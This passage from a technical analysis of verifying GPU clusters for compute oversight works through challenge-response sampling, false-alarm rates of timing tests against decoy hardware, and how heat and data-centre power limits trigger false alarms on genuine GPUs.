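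The verifier can avoid this by making all 100,000 GPUs do the challenge together and sampling only the answers. In the chain of 1,000 matrix products described earlier, each GPU sends a list of hashes before the deadline, totaling 3.2 gigabytes for the whole cluster. The verifier then picks 300 GPUs at random and requests ten full matrices from each. These come to 810 gigabytes, which takes 11 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. Ten matrices from every GPU would be 270 terabytes. The job can resume during the transfer, as long as the sampled GPUs keep their answers in main memory.

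### How many honest GPUs would fail

Checking 300 GPUs a week with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces at least one false alarm in about 26 percent of weeks, and about 16 false alarms a year. At 0.5 percent, the rate that Ivanov and colleagues allowed for SAGE on a single card, the same checks would produce 78 a year. Timing all 100,000 GPUs every week would produce 100 false alarms a week at the lower rate and 500 at the higher one.

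At a given false-alarm rate, an alarm is stronger evidence when more of the GPUs are decoys. If 1 percent are decoys, about ten out of eleven alarms are real, but if only ten GPUs are decoys, about ten out of eleven are false. Most owners are presumably honest, so a regulator who inspected many clusters would see mainly false alarms.

If genuine GPUs failed the first test only by chance, a second test would clear most of them. Only one genuine GPU in a million would fail both, or 0.1 per pass over the cluster. But inherently slow GPUs would fail again, and other causes, such as heat, affect many GPUs at once. The Llama 3 job ran 1 to 2 percent slower at the hottest time of day, so a test at noon would fail more genuine GPUs than the same test at night.

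Power limits could cause much larger groups of false alarms. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When a piece of power equipment there nears its limit, Meta lowers the power limit of every GPU that equipment supplies. The site has 60 main switchboards, each serving about 1,400 GPUs on average, so one switchboard nearing its limit could slow that many genuine GPUs together. The effect on a test depends on what the test measures and how far the limit drops. The GB200's memory bandwidth stays the same when the limit drops from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, but falls by 15 percent at 800 watts. A verifier would need the power settings at the time of the test, and would have to get them from the operator.

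Investigating false alarms costs little if the operator handles many together. Running level 3 on 100 suspect nodes takes 467 GPU-hours, or about $1,300 at the October transaction price. If the operator removed the nodes one by one and restarted the job each time, the 100 restarts would take almost 17 hours, a tenth of the week. Replacing them all in one restart would take ten minutes, but the operator would need 100 spare nodes, nine times as many as the rolling tests need.
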